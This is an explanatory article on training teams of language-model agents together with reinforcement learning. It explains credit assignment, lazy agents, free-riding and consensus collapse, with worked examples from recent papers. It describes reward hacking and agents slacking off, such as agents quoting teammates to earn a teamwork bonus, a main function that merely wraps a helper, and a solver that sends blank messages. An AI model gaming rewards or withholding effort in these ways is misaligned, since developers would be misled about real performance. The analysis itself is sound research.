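# Lazy agents, free-riding and consensus collapse in jointly trained language-model teams

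## What does it mean to train language models as a team?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a *token*) at a time. Developers increasingly run several of them on one task. For example, one model plans and another carries out the plan, or one writes code and another writes tests for it. They exchange messages until one of them submits a result. An *agent* is a language model acting in one role, with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text it can use when it writes. Most such teams are ordinary models that developers have simply told to cooperate. Training them together is newer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) includes a timeline of the field, and nearly all the work on it appeared in the 18 months up to mid-2026.

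Researchers have reported four ways these teams go wrong. One agent does the work while the others add little, the agents agree too soon, their reasoning becomes alike, or the team learns to score well on a measure of teamwork without working any better. These failures are easier to understand with some idea of how the training works.

### Prompting, training, and training together

Prompting a team of language models changes only their instructions, while reinforcement learning changes their *weights*, the numbers that determine what a model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. *Joint training* means updating the models in two or more of the team's roles, using attempts they made together.

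How much that last condition matters depends on the task. *STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents on finding a route across a ten-by-ten grid. One agent ran tools, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. A single untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved 5% of the grids, and an untrained pair solved 10%. Training each agent alone and then pairing them raised this to 16%, while training them jointly raised it to 96%. When the jointly trained models swapped roles, success fell to 6%, so each had learned its own part of the job rather than route-finding in general. This combination of task and model favoured joint training, however. An untrained pair of the larger Qwen3-8B already solved 71% of the grids, and on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, joint training changed that pair's score of 56.5% by less than half a percentage point.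 Each agent was also rewarded for its own subtask as well as for the team's result, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a shared reward.

Some developers train one agent and freeze the rest. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned to act as an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task and assigns parts to other agents, while the weights of those other agents stayed fixed. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained every member of its team, reports that Kimi's developers cited instability and the difficulty of telling which agent deserved credit. Freezing the other agents makes learning simpler, because in joint training each agent's partners change while it is adapting to them. ReMA, which trained a planner with a solver, and MAPoRL, which trained models to debate, both used joint training.

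Agents in a team can also either share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions, or each have their own (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Dr. MAS*). With shared weights, what the model learns in one role affects how it behaves in the others, for better or worse. Zhao and colleagues compared the two options on Qwen3-1.7B. Separate weights did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark (24.0% against 20.9%), and shared weights did better on the olympiad problems (39.6% against 35.2%). They suggest this is because writing code and writing tests are distinct skills, while two agents doing mathematics can learn from each other's examples. That may be right, but with the 8B model the olympiad gap nearly disappeared, and separate weights did better on two other mathematics tests.

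### One rollout, step by step

In a simple example, a team of two agents, a solver and a checker, works on a mathematics problem. The training program instructs the solver to find the answer and the checker to look for mistakes. The solver writes an attempt, which the program copies into the checker's context. The checker then writes a reply, which the program copies into the solver's context. After a set number of turns, the solver submits a final answer. A grader compares it with the known solution and returns a *team reward*, a single score for the team's result that every agent receives. In this example, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full record of this process, including the messages, is called a *rollout*.

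The program then runs the same problem several more times. Models generate words partly at random, so the rollouts differ, and some succeed where others fail. The program updates the weights only after comparing the scores.

The update applies only to the text that an agent wrote. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), for instance, leaves instructions, tool results and received messages out of the calculation, as do Zarov and colleagues. The solver therefore does not learn to produce objections merely because the checker sent it some. If the two agents share weights, the objections do train the shared model, but as text to write when it is instructed to act as a checker.

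### Turning scores into updates

A reward of 1 is more informative on a problem that the team almost never solves than on one that it always solves. Training methods therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the actions taken. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made the method famous with a single model. The training rewarded correct final answers in a required format and put no constraint on the reasoning, and the model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Zhang finds that GRPO is also the default in most papers on training teams.

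For a team, the advantage of rollout *i* is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the team reward, μ is the mean reward of the group of rollouts, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from the mean.

Suppose four rollouts of one problem earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update raises the probability of the text in the two successful rollouts and lowers it in the two failures. If only one of the four had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Zarov and colleagues drop such groups.

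GRPO was developed for single models and does not fit teams perfectly. It compares several attempts with one another, which is fair only if they start from the same text. In a team, the attempts no longer share the same text after the opening message, because each agent's context then includes what its teammates wrote. Zhao and colleagues found that applying GRPO unchanged could leave a team worse than no training. Their 8B pair fell from 17.6% to 10.3% on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. They instead sample several candidate messages from each agent at each turn, all from the same context, and compare only those.

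Feng and colleagues identify a different mismatch, which arises because some agents act more often than others, and often in rollouts that go unusually well or badly. The group's mean reward can then be a poor baseline for those agents. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6 percentage points in mathematics and 15.2 in search. This changes the scale of the updates, but all of an agent's messages within a rollout still get the same advantage.

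### Flat credit and the blank message

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent or action contributed to the result. The simplest approach, *flat credit*, skips this step and gives every agent and every token in a rollout the same advantage. The table shows how this can affect the solver and the checker.

| Rollout | What the checker wrote | Team reward | Advantage of every token |
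|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blank message; the solver was right anyway | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | A correct objection, which the solver used | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | A correct objection, which the solver ignored | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A mistaken objection, which the solver accepted | 0 | −1 |

In rollout 1, the blank message receives +1 per token, the same as the step in which the solver solved the problem, although a long derivation has more weight in the whole update because it has more tokens. Rollout 3 is arguably worse, since the checker objected correctly and training now makes that objection less likely. Across the group, the signals for correct objections cancel out, while the blank message gets a net positive signal. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the general problem that, under a shared final reward, both agents get the same signal even when one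 contributes little or does harm.

Four rollouts are very few, however, so part of this result is luck. Jha and colleagues point out that credit for behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out. If the checker had also sent a blank message in rollout 4, the +1 and the −1 would have offset each other. Over thousands of problems, blank messages become more common only if they are correlated with success. This can happen when the checker's objections mislead the solver more often than they help. Flat credit will then teach the checker to keep quiet, even though it would be more useful if it learned to object well.

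Zhang argues that length makes the problem harder, because the effect of any single decision is harder to distinguish from noise when more decisions share one final score. Zhang makes this argument informally and does not say how fast the difficulty grows. Flat credit does not necessarily fail in practice, since Zarov and colleagues used it to train teams of up to nine agents.

### A small example of cooperative training

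In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models with a joint reward. Each model has its own weights. Their method, MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give advantages of 0.5, 0.5, -0.5 and -0.5.

In the coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. In the simplest version, neither sees the other's work. A program joins the two pieces and awards points in stages, first for having both functions, then for valid Python, then for passing tests, with a final bonus if the main function makes proper use of the helper. Both agents receive the total. Joint training improved the pair on both sets of problems tested, but the trained pair beat a single model of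 roughly its combined size only on the set chosen because its problems divide naturally. On that set, the pair passed 40.1% of the tests before training and 71.2% after, while the single model passed 63.4%, or 66.7% after training of its own. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the pair improved from 42.5% to 61.6%, compared with 64.8% for the single model.

HumanEval also exposed a weakness in the reward. Some of its problems, such as finding the length of a string, hardly divide, and on these the agents drifted towards a main function that merely wrapped the helper. Counting function calls would make this look like cooperation. The reward for a second task, writing summaries, was looser still, because it measured length, overlap in vocabulary and the use of transition words but did not depend on accuracy. The trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, against 23.2%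 for an untrained pair writing in parallel.

### Four failures, and why the symptoms mislead

A *lazy agent* is one whose actions have little effect on the team's result, whatever the cause. An example is a reviewer that answers "looks fine" to every draft and whose team scores just as well without it. *Free-riding* is narrower. It means contributing little because the agent shares the benefit of others' work and avoids a penalty on its own. If each agent receives a small penalty for every token it writes, the reviewer can increase its reward by writing less. Without any such penalty, the reviewer may still be lazy, but it is not free-riding.

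*Consensus collapse* happens when agents converge on one answer before any of them has properly tested it. Suppose three agents are working out the dose of a drug. Two correctly arrive at 40 milligrams, but the third argues fluently for 400, and after one exchange all three answer 400.

*Homogenization* is a loss of difference between agents' answers, errors or ways of reasoning. It can happen even if the agents never communicate. Suppose four agents search a program for a bug, and each starts in a different file before training. If they all start in the same file after training and miss the same bug, the four searches achieve no more than one would.

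*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. For example, if a team earns a bonus for every message that builds on a teammate's idea, the agents might learn to open each message by quoting the previous one, which raises their bonus without helping them solve more problems.

A transcript alone isn't enough to identify any of these. A checker that has gone silent may be saving tokens, or flat credit may have reinforced its silence by accident. The solver may have stopped using the checker's objections, so the checker gains nothing by writing them. Or the solver may no longer make mistakes on these problems, in which case silence is the right behaviour and harder problems should bring the objections back. Removing a penalty on tokens would help only in the first case, which is free-riding.

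Unanimity is just as ambiguous, since three agents may agree because each worked out the answer, because two copied the third, because they share weights and therefore habits, or because training rewarded agreement. Recording each agent's answer before they exchange messages helps distinguish copying from the other causes. Running the same test on a team that is prompted but not jointly trained also helps, because if those agents agree too soon or reason alike, joint training did not cause it.

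## When does an agent gain by leaving the work to others?

Suppose a solver answers 70% of problems correctly on its own and 80% when a helper agent sends it a hint. The team reward is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a hint raises each agent's expected reward by 0.10. Suppose the training program also subtracts a penalty from the helper's reward for writing the hint.

| Cost of a hint to the helper | Change in the helper's reward | Change in the pair's total reward |
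|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

If giving hints carries no penalty, both agents gain when the helper gives them, and a helper that stays silent has failed to learn this. With a penalty of 0.15, the helper loses 0.05 overall by helping, although the pair gains 0.05. Economists call this a public-goods problem, because one party bears the loss for a benefit that everyone shares. With a penalty of 0.25, the pair also loses overall, so silence is efficient.

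The pair's total counts each right answer twice, once per agent. A developer who benefits from a right answer only once would value the hint at 0.10. If the hint really costs 0.15 in computing, the developer would therefore choose to go without it, as the helper does. More generally, an agent that receives the whole team reward and is charged only for its own work has the same incentive as a developer who wants to maximize the value of right answers minus computing costs, as long as the agent's work does not raise its partners' costs. Their incentives can differ when the charge overstates the real cost, or when the agents split one reward between them. With half the reward each, the helper would gain only 0.05 from helping, so it would refuse if the hint cost 0.07, even though the developer would gain 0.03 after that cost.

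### Silence without any cost

Even when hints are free, training may take a long time to discover that they help. The standard error of the gap between two success rates, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n)

with n rollouts of each kind. The gap of 0.10 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, at about 150 rollouts with a hint and 150 without.

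Each training update uses much less evidence than that. In a group of eight rollouts, four with a hint and four without, the hinted rollouts have more successes 47% of the time, the same number 31% of the time, and fewer 22% of the time. When they have fewer, the update makes the helper less likely to give hints. The updates still favour helping on average, so noise alone mostly slows learning. Learning is slower still if the helper rarely gives hints. With hints in only 5% of rollouts, reaching the same confidence takes about 1,400 rollouts in total instead of 300.

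Zhang lists free-riding under a shared reward as an open problem, because silent agents get the same credit as the rest. But when giving hints carries no penalty, a helper gains nothing by staying silent, since its team succeeds less often. A training formula can also favour silence by accident, for instance through the way it averages over turns, but that is a separate problem from a weak training signal.

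When a team shares one reward, each agent's training signal gets noisier as the team grows. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but that each agent's update also varies with how its teammates happen to perform. In their largest experiment, nine copies of a small Llama model each answered a school mathematics problem without seeing the others' work. A router then picked one answer at random, and the team reward depended only on that answer, so eight times out of nine an agent's reward reflected another agent's answer. They compared the shared reward with an estimate of what each agent's own answer had added. Both give the same update on average, but before training, the mean squared update under the shared reward was about 2.4 times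 as large as under the estimate with three agents and 11 times as large with nine, for the one role they report.

The noise mattered once the updates were large. At one learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights), four of the ten agents trained on the shared reward ended more than five percentage points below their untrained accuracy, while none of the ten trained on the quieter signal did. At half that rate, no agent fell that far, and the average gains were 2.8 points with the shared reward and 4.9 with the quieter signal. In separate teams of three, the shared reward did no worse than the alternatives. So noise alone can damage an agent that gains nothing by doing less work, although these agents lost accuracy rather than falling silent, and they never exchanged messages.

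### The original lazy agent

An agent can also learn to do nothing from a perfectly accurate signal. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, which studied small game-playing networks rather than language models. When they trained a single learner to control two agents, it settled on policies that left one active and the other idle. They explain that one agent happens to learn something useful first. The other agent's exploration then interferes and lowers the team reward, so training discourages it from exploring.

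They give the example of a two-player football team whose only reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots have worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting, even though shooting itself carries no penalty. Passing may be the best choice for the team at the time, but a player who never shoots doesn't get better at it, and the team misses out on having two good scorers. The same could happen to the helper. Its first clumsy hints might lower the solver's success from 70% to 65%, and training would suppress them long before they became good enough to raise it to 80%.

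Sunehag and colleagues tried to give each agent a clearer signal by learning to divide up the team's prospects. In their method, Q is the total future reward that the team can expect, given what the agents have seen and what they do next. The network approximates it as a sum with one term per agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d)

Here h_i is what agent i has observed, a_i is its action and d is the number of agents. Training adjusts the terms until their sum predicts the team reward, without any information about which agent earned it. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own term, which also maximizes the sum. In Fetch, a game where two agents carry items back to a drop point, the team scored 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The learned terms mostly separated one agent's deliveries from the other's, even though both agents received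 the full team reward.

Across seven versions of three games, this method clearly beat a single central learner and agents that learned separately from the team reward. But on the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, agents with separate weights still suffered from laziness, while agents that shared weights and knew their roles learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights probably helps because anything the active agent learns is immediately available to the idle one. But sharing caused problems in another game, where one agent's actions earned ten times as much as the other's.

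These remedies only partly suit language-model teams. Adding up the agents' values only works if each agent's work has a value of its own, but a hint worth ten points with this solver is worth nothing without a solver. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. Sharing weights also helps less when the two roles have different instructions, since learning to solve problems does not necessarily teach a model to write good hints. However, value decomposition may be less necessary than it seemed in 2017, because agents often learn despite the handicap of a weak signal. Zarov and colleagues point to later studies in which agents with shared weights, trained on the team reward alone, matched value-decomposition methods on the video game StarCraft.

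### When the helper pays and everyone benefits

In a standard public-goods game, each of N players starts with e points and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by α, which is more than 1 but less than N, and divides it equally. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write player i's payoff as

π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c₁ + … + c_N) / N

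where c_i is the player's contribution. They used seven agents, 20 points each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pot, each point put in costs the contributor 1 and returns about 0.23. Everyone ends a round with 32 points if all contribute everything and with 20 if nobody contributes, but a player who gives nothing while the other six give everything ends with about 47. Whatever the others do, giving nothing pays best. Zero contribution by everyone is therefore the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

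Untrained language models often ignore this logic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran 15 rounds in which agents could also join a group whose members could fine or reward one another. The instructions gave the rules but suggested no goal. On average, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 points and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 points or fewer. The researchers conclude that reasoning models cooperate less. That holds on average, but at one setting the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 11.1 points and never contributed 5 or fewer. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025.

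*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent maximizing its own reward, consistently pushed models from several families towards greedy policies in games of this type. A model that is generous when prompted may therefore become greedy after such training.

An agent can also gain by delaying work that lowers only its own payoff. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies agents that must complete a number of units of work before a deadline. Each unit lowers the payoff of the agent that does it, and failure lowers everyone's. Suppose failure lowers an agent's payoff by 10 and each unit of work lowers it by 2, so the agent would do at most five units to avoid failure. If the task needs four units in ten steps, the agent's best plan is to idle for six steps,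 in case another agent does some of the work, and then work without a break until the deadline. If the task needs six units and nobody else helps, it does nothing. The paper also shows that once an agent commits to finishing, less capable agents stop contributing. These results come from theory and small simulations without language models, but they suggest that free-riding can look like ordinary lateness, and that a team could meet every deadline while one member did all the work.

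In joint training, agents are penalized individually for working only if the developer writes this into the reward, for instance by penalizing each agent for its own tokens. A penalty on the whole team doesn't create the same problem, because the helper can't avoid it by shifting work to the solver. Zarov and colleagues say the reward for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes a shared latency penalty. Individual rewards can also encourage work. The subtask rewards that Zhao and colleagues used could outweigh the penalty for helping, but an agent may then earn them by doing its subtask well in a way that doesn't help its partner.

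Dropping the private charge should end free-riding, but a helper that never received a clear training signal would stay silent. It would need more rollouts, better credit assignment or practice with a patient partner. A developer can test whether a helper's silence is efficient by instructing it to help and checking whether success rises enough to justify the help. Poor results may only mean that the helper is out of practice, as the football example suggests.

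### Redesigning the payoff

The simplest way to stop free-riding is to remove the private cost, but a developer may want to keep it because tokens cost money. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) keep the cost and change the rest of the reward in *Everyone Contributes!*, using a method they call MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game).

The agents take turns in a fixed order, each writing one contribution. An agent sees the task and either the previous agent's contribution (partial observation) or all earlier ones (full observation). An evaluator then gives every contribution a score, c_i. The last contribution is the team's answer, so its score is also the final score, C. The team succeeds if C reaches a threshold, B.

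Liang and colleagues start from a version of the public-goods game in which the project fails unless contributions reach a threshold:

U_i = −(own cost) + (ρ/n) × (total contributions) − P if the total is below B

Each of the n agents pays for its own contribution and receives an equal share of a return whose size is set by ρ. If the project fails, every agent pays a penalty, P. The redesigned reward puts the final score in place of the total and adds a bonus:

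R_i = −(own cost) + (ρ/n) × C − P if C is below B + γ × (c_i / B) × C

The bonus grows with both the agent's own score and the final score, and γ sets its size. In training, Liang and colleagues used three agents with ρ = 1.8, γ = 1.5 and B = 0.85. If the final score is 0.9, each agent receives 0.54 from the shared return. An agent whose own contribution scored 0.8 also receives a bonus of 1.27, and one that scored 0.4 receives a bonus of 0.64. An agent can therefore gain more by raising its own score than it receives from the shared return.

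Their main theorem concerns *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing its plan at any point in the sequence, even after an unexpected move by another agent. The proof works backwards from the last agent. Whatever the others have written, the last agent does its best, because each improvement in its score is worth more than the effort it takes. Given this, the same reasoning applies to the agent before it, and so on back to the first. Since each agent has only one best choice, the equilibrium is unique.

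The argument needs two assumptions about language models. Scores must have an upper limit, and a lower limit above zero because a model always writes something when prompted. Costs must rise with quality, and rise faster as quality improves. The theorem also sets three conditions on the reward. An agent's share of the return, ρ/n, must exceed the cost of one more unit of quality for every agent, even at the highest quality. The bonus and the failure penalty must both be large enough.

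The result depends almost entirely on the condition on ρ/n. The proof in the first version of *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats the return as proportional to the sum of the contributions, so an extra unit always earns ρ/n, which by assumption is more than its cost. The agents would therefore contribute as much as they could even without a bonus or penalty. A public-goods game is a dilemma only because each agent's share of the return is smaller than the cost, as with the 0.23 returned on each point above, and the condition removes that dilemma. In the 70/80 example, this would mean raising the team reward from 1 to more than 1.5, so that ten percentage points of success are worth more to the helper than its cost of 0.15.

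The bonus could matter more in the game as the paper defines it, where the final score is the last agent's alone and an early agent may have little influence on it. However, the proof in the first version covers a slightly different game, in which the bonus multiplies an agent's score by the previous agent's. The theorem's main result, that every agent contributes a positive amount, also follows directly from the assumption that the lowest possible score is above zero. The proof contains the stronger claim that every agent contributes as much as it can.

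A simulation in the first version gave a different result. With three idealized agents whose contributions could range from 0 to 1, the calculated equilibrium was 0.267, 1 and 1, so the first agent held back most of what it could have contributed. This does not contradict the theorem, because the simulation violated the theorem's assumptions by allowing contributions of zero and setting the failure penalty at 0.5, when the theorem requires more than 2.1. The simulation does show that the incentive to contribute is weakest for the first agent, which has no predecessor to build on.

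### What MAC-SPGG trained, and how well it did

Liang and colleagues kept the weights of all three language models fixed and trained a small controller for each one. The controller takes as input an encoding of the task, the team's progress and the agent's position, and sets six parameters for the model's text generation, such as how random its word choices are and how many tokens it may write. This is not joint training, although the controllers learned from episodes in which the agents worked together to summarize news articles.

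The team consisted of SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in that order. Liang and colleagues tested it on programming (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and summaries (SummEval). They compared it with single models and four other ways of combining models, including CAMEL, in which the models play assigned roles, and ECON, in which a coordinator directs agents that can't see one another's work.

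| System | HumanEval (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | SummEval (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 64.6 | 66 | 89 | 4.677 |
| Qwen3-8B alone, shown worked examples | 72.0 | 67 | 92 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, shown worked examples | 72.6 | 70 | 90 | – |
| Majority vote | – | 71 | 84 | – |
| Debate | – | 66 | 86 | – |
| CAMEL | 48.8 | 42 | 88 | – |
| ECON | 70.7 | 64 | 89 | 4.590 |
| MAC-SPGG, partial observation | 67.1 | 75 | 95 | 4.449 |
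| MAC-SPGG, full observation | 73.8 | 69 | 93 | 4.728 |

The better version of MAC-SPGG leads on every benchmark, but which version is better varies, and some of the leads are small. On HumanEval, it beats Llama alone by two problems out of 164, and on MMLU it beats a majority vote by four questions out of 100. Changing the order of the agents affected the score by more than either lead. Under partial observation, the MMLU score ranged from 48% to 78% depending on which agent went last, and both orders that ended with the tiny SmolLM2 scored below 60%.

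Liang and colleagues also ran the teams without the mechanism, and found that adding it raised GSM8K scores by 14 to 21 percentage points and MMLU scores by 1 to 12. On GSM8K, three copies of Qwen without the mechanism scored 77% or 74%, while one Qwen on its own scored 89%. Much of the GSM8K gain may therefore come from fixing whatever made the teams worse than a single model, which better generation settings could do without any change in incentives. The reported comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off. A more direct test would train the controllers once on the original payoff and once on the redesigned one, and measure whether any agent slacked under the first.

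### From an equilibrium to a trained team

At an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its own behaviour alone, but training may not reach one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* compares two training methods on the same kind of games. The ordinary method produced greedy agents. A modified method, which takes account of how an agent's actions affect its partner's learning, produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors. The payoffs alone therefore did not determine which behaviour the models learned.

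MAC-SPGG has an easier task than this in one respect. Under the theorem's conditions, contributing more raises an agent's reward whatever the others do, so the agent does not need to predict them. Training only has to keep increasing the reward, and it should succeed if the mathematical game describes the team accurately. But the game may not. In the proof, an agent chooses its quality directly. In the experiment, a controller chooses a token limit and a degree of randomness, gets back one noisy score, and may have no setting that turns a poor contribution into a good one. The failure penalty also gives little guidance when every attempt falls short of the threshold, because the penalty is then the same for all of them. And in the 70/80 example, free hints fully satisfy the theorem's main requirement because helping brings a net gain in reward, yet the helper still needs hundreds of rollouts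 to detect that gain.

The other weak point is the contribution score, which measures the quality of an agent's text. The bonus rewards that quality even if the text didn't help the next agent. A three-word hint that corrects the solver's only mistake would probably score badly as an answer, while a full solution that the solver ignores would score well. An agent that maximizes this reward learns to write good answers of its own, which is valuable when each agent improves on the last one's draft but could be useless in a team where the roles are meant to differ.

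The scores for summaries are also uncertain because they come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liang and colleagues trained to imitate human ratings. On summaries held out from its training, its ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, down from 1.20 before training, although the average error for coherence rose from 0.67 to 0.76. This evaluator supplied both the team's training reward and the SummEval results in the table. The full-observation team's 0.05-point lead over Qwen alone is therefore on the measure the team was trained to maximize, and human readers might not notice it. Scores for mathematics and multiple-choice questions can be more reliable because the evaluator can check the answer, but it still checks the agent's own answer rather than its effect on the team. Measuring that effect requires running the team again without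 the agent's contribution. For a hint that improves results by ten percentage points, comparing separate runs would take about 150 runs with the hint and 150 without.

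## What happened when a planner and a solver were trained together?

In one jointly trained team, the solver seems to have stopped contributing even though it had no reason to free-ride, since its work carried no penalty. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced this team, which is also called ReMA. A planner reads a mathematics problem and writes an instruction, and a solver carries it out. The two alternate until the planner writes a marker that means the work is finished, and the solver then states the final answer. Both agents share the weights of one Qwen2.5-7B model. The team reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and the planner has written the marker, and every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage.

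Wan and colleagues first taught the model this format with 800 sample conversations and then trained it with GRPO. Under one set of limits on the number and length of turns, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average score on seven test sets rose by about five percentage points. Under some other limits, the model either repeated itself at length within a turn or began to write empty messages after a few turns.

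### A solver that writes nothing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that the empty messages are a sign of a lazy agent. In the ReMA teams they trained, the solver often left its intermediate turns blank, or only copied or summarized what the planner had written. One problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner counted two Ls but overlooked the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver replied with a blank message, the planner declared the work finished, and the solver submitted 2,520 instead of the correct answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A team trained with the paper's method, Dr. MAMR (Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right), solved the problem because the planner asked which letters repeat and the solver counted them.

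To measure how much each agent contributes, the researchers adapted a test of *causal influence*. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. The test blocks all attention to one message and compares the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. It measures the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. A blank message should score close to zero, because blocking it removes almost nothing.

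| Team | Solver's influence | Score on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | Far below the planner's | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | Closer to the planner's, but still below the untrained level | 75.6 |
| Trained with Dr. MAMR | Rises during training | 78.4 |

The new instructions in the third row forbade the solver from sending blank or trivial messages and asked the planner not to calculate the final answer. The planner's original instructions had not ruled out calculating the answer, and had invited it to break the solution into steps and confirm the answer. A few extra sentences narrowed the gap, so part of the problem may have been that the original instructions did not clearly assign the calculation to the solver.

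The best evidence for laziness is how each agent's influence changed over a training run. Under ReMA, the solver's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The two agents share weights, so a general change in how the model uses earlier text would probably have moved both agents' influence in the same direction.

### Three problems out of 500

The test scores are much weaker evidence. MATH500 has 500 problems, so the standard error of a score near 75% is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The drop after ReMA training is three problems, and the gain from the new instructions is six. Dr. MAMR leads ReMA by 20 problems in the table above and by 21 in the main results, where it scores 78.6%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a 21-problem lead is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Comparing the systems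 problem by problem could give a firmer answer, but Zhang and colleagues report only the totals.

The first two scores may also not belong to the teams in question. Wan and colleagues had already published the same MATH500 scores, 75.0 for a single untrained model reasoning step by step and 74.4 for a simpler ReMA team in which the planner writes one plan, the solver writes one answer, and each has its own weights. Across seven benchmarks, all seven untrained scores and four of the seven ReMA scores match to two decimal places in both papers, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused them. If so, the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 comes from a team with a single exchange, whose solver had no intermediate turns to leave blank.

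That simpler team averaged 53.1%, compared with 50.2% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the same model trained alone. This gain is also fragile, because it depends on solving four more of the 30 competition problems in AIME24 and four more of the 40 problems in AMC23. On four of the other five benchmarks, the team scored slightly below the untrained model.

### Does dividing by the number of turns reward silence?

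Zhang and colleagues trace the solver's silence to a detail of the training formula. If we leave out the terms that limit the size of each update, rollout i contributes

(1/T_i) × (r_i1 A_i + r_i2 A_i + … )

with one term for each of its T_i turns. A_i is the rollout's advantage, and r_it compares how likely the current model is to write turn t with how likely the model was when it wrote it. At the start of an update r is 1, so every turn has a weight of A_i/T_i. The division stops rollouts with many turns from dominating the update.

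| Advantage | Weight per turn, two-turn rollout | Weight per turn, five-turn rollout |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

When both rollouts succeed, training reinforces each turn of the shorter one 2.5 times as strongly. The paper's theorem generalizes this to a short and a long rollout that continue from the same point and earn the same reward. At the same turn in each, the short rollout has the larger gradient (the change that training would make to the weights) unless the long one's gradient was more than T_long/T_short times as large before division by the number of turns. That ratio is 2.5 here. Zhang and colleagues also found that during the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied turns had fewer turns than the others. They conclude that the division teaches agents to be lazy.

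When a short and a long rollout both fail, training penalizes each turn of the short one more. The 2025 preprint says the reverse and concludes that the bias favours short rollouts even in this case. Its theorem compares only the sizes of the gradients, and when the advantage is negative, a larger gradient means a larger penalty. In the second row of the table, each turn of the short failure gets −0.5 and each turn of the long one gets −0.2. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes the same pattern for single models when the formula divides by the number of tokens, with short correct answers getting more reinforcement and long wrong answers getting less punishment. In the abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues still present their analysis as showing why lazy behaviour naturally arises.

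Correcting the sign changes the conclusion. Suppose a group contains eight rollouts of the same problem, four with two turns and four with five. Four of the eight succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. The weights on the first turn then add up to the following totals.

| Successes | Total for short rollouts | Total for long rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 short, 2 of 4 long | 0 | 0 |
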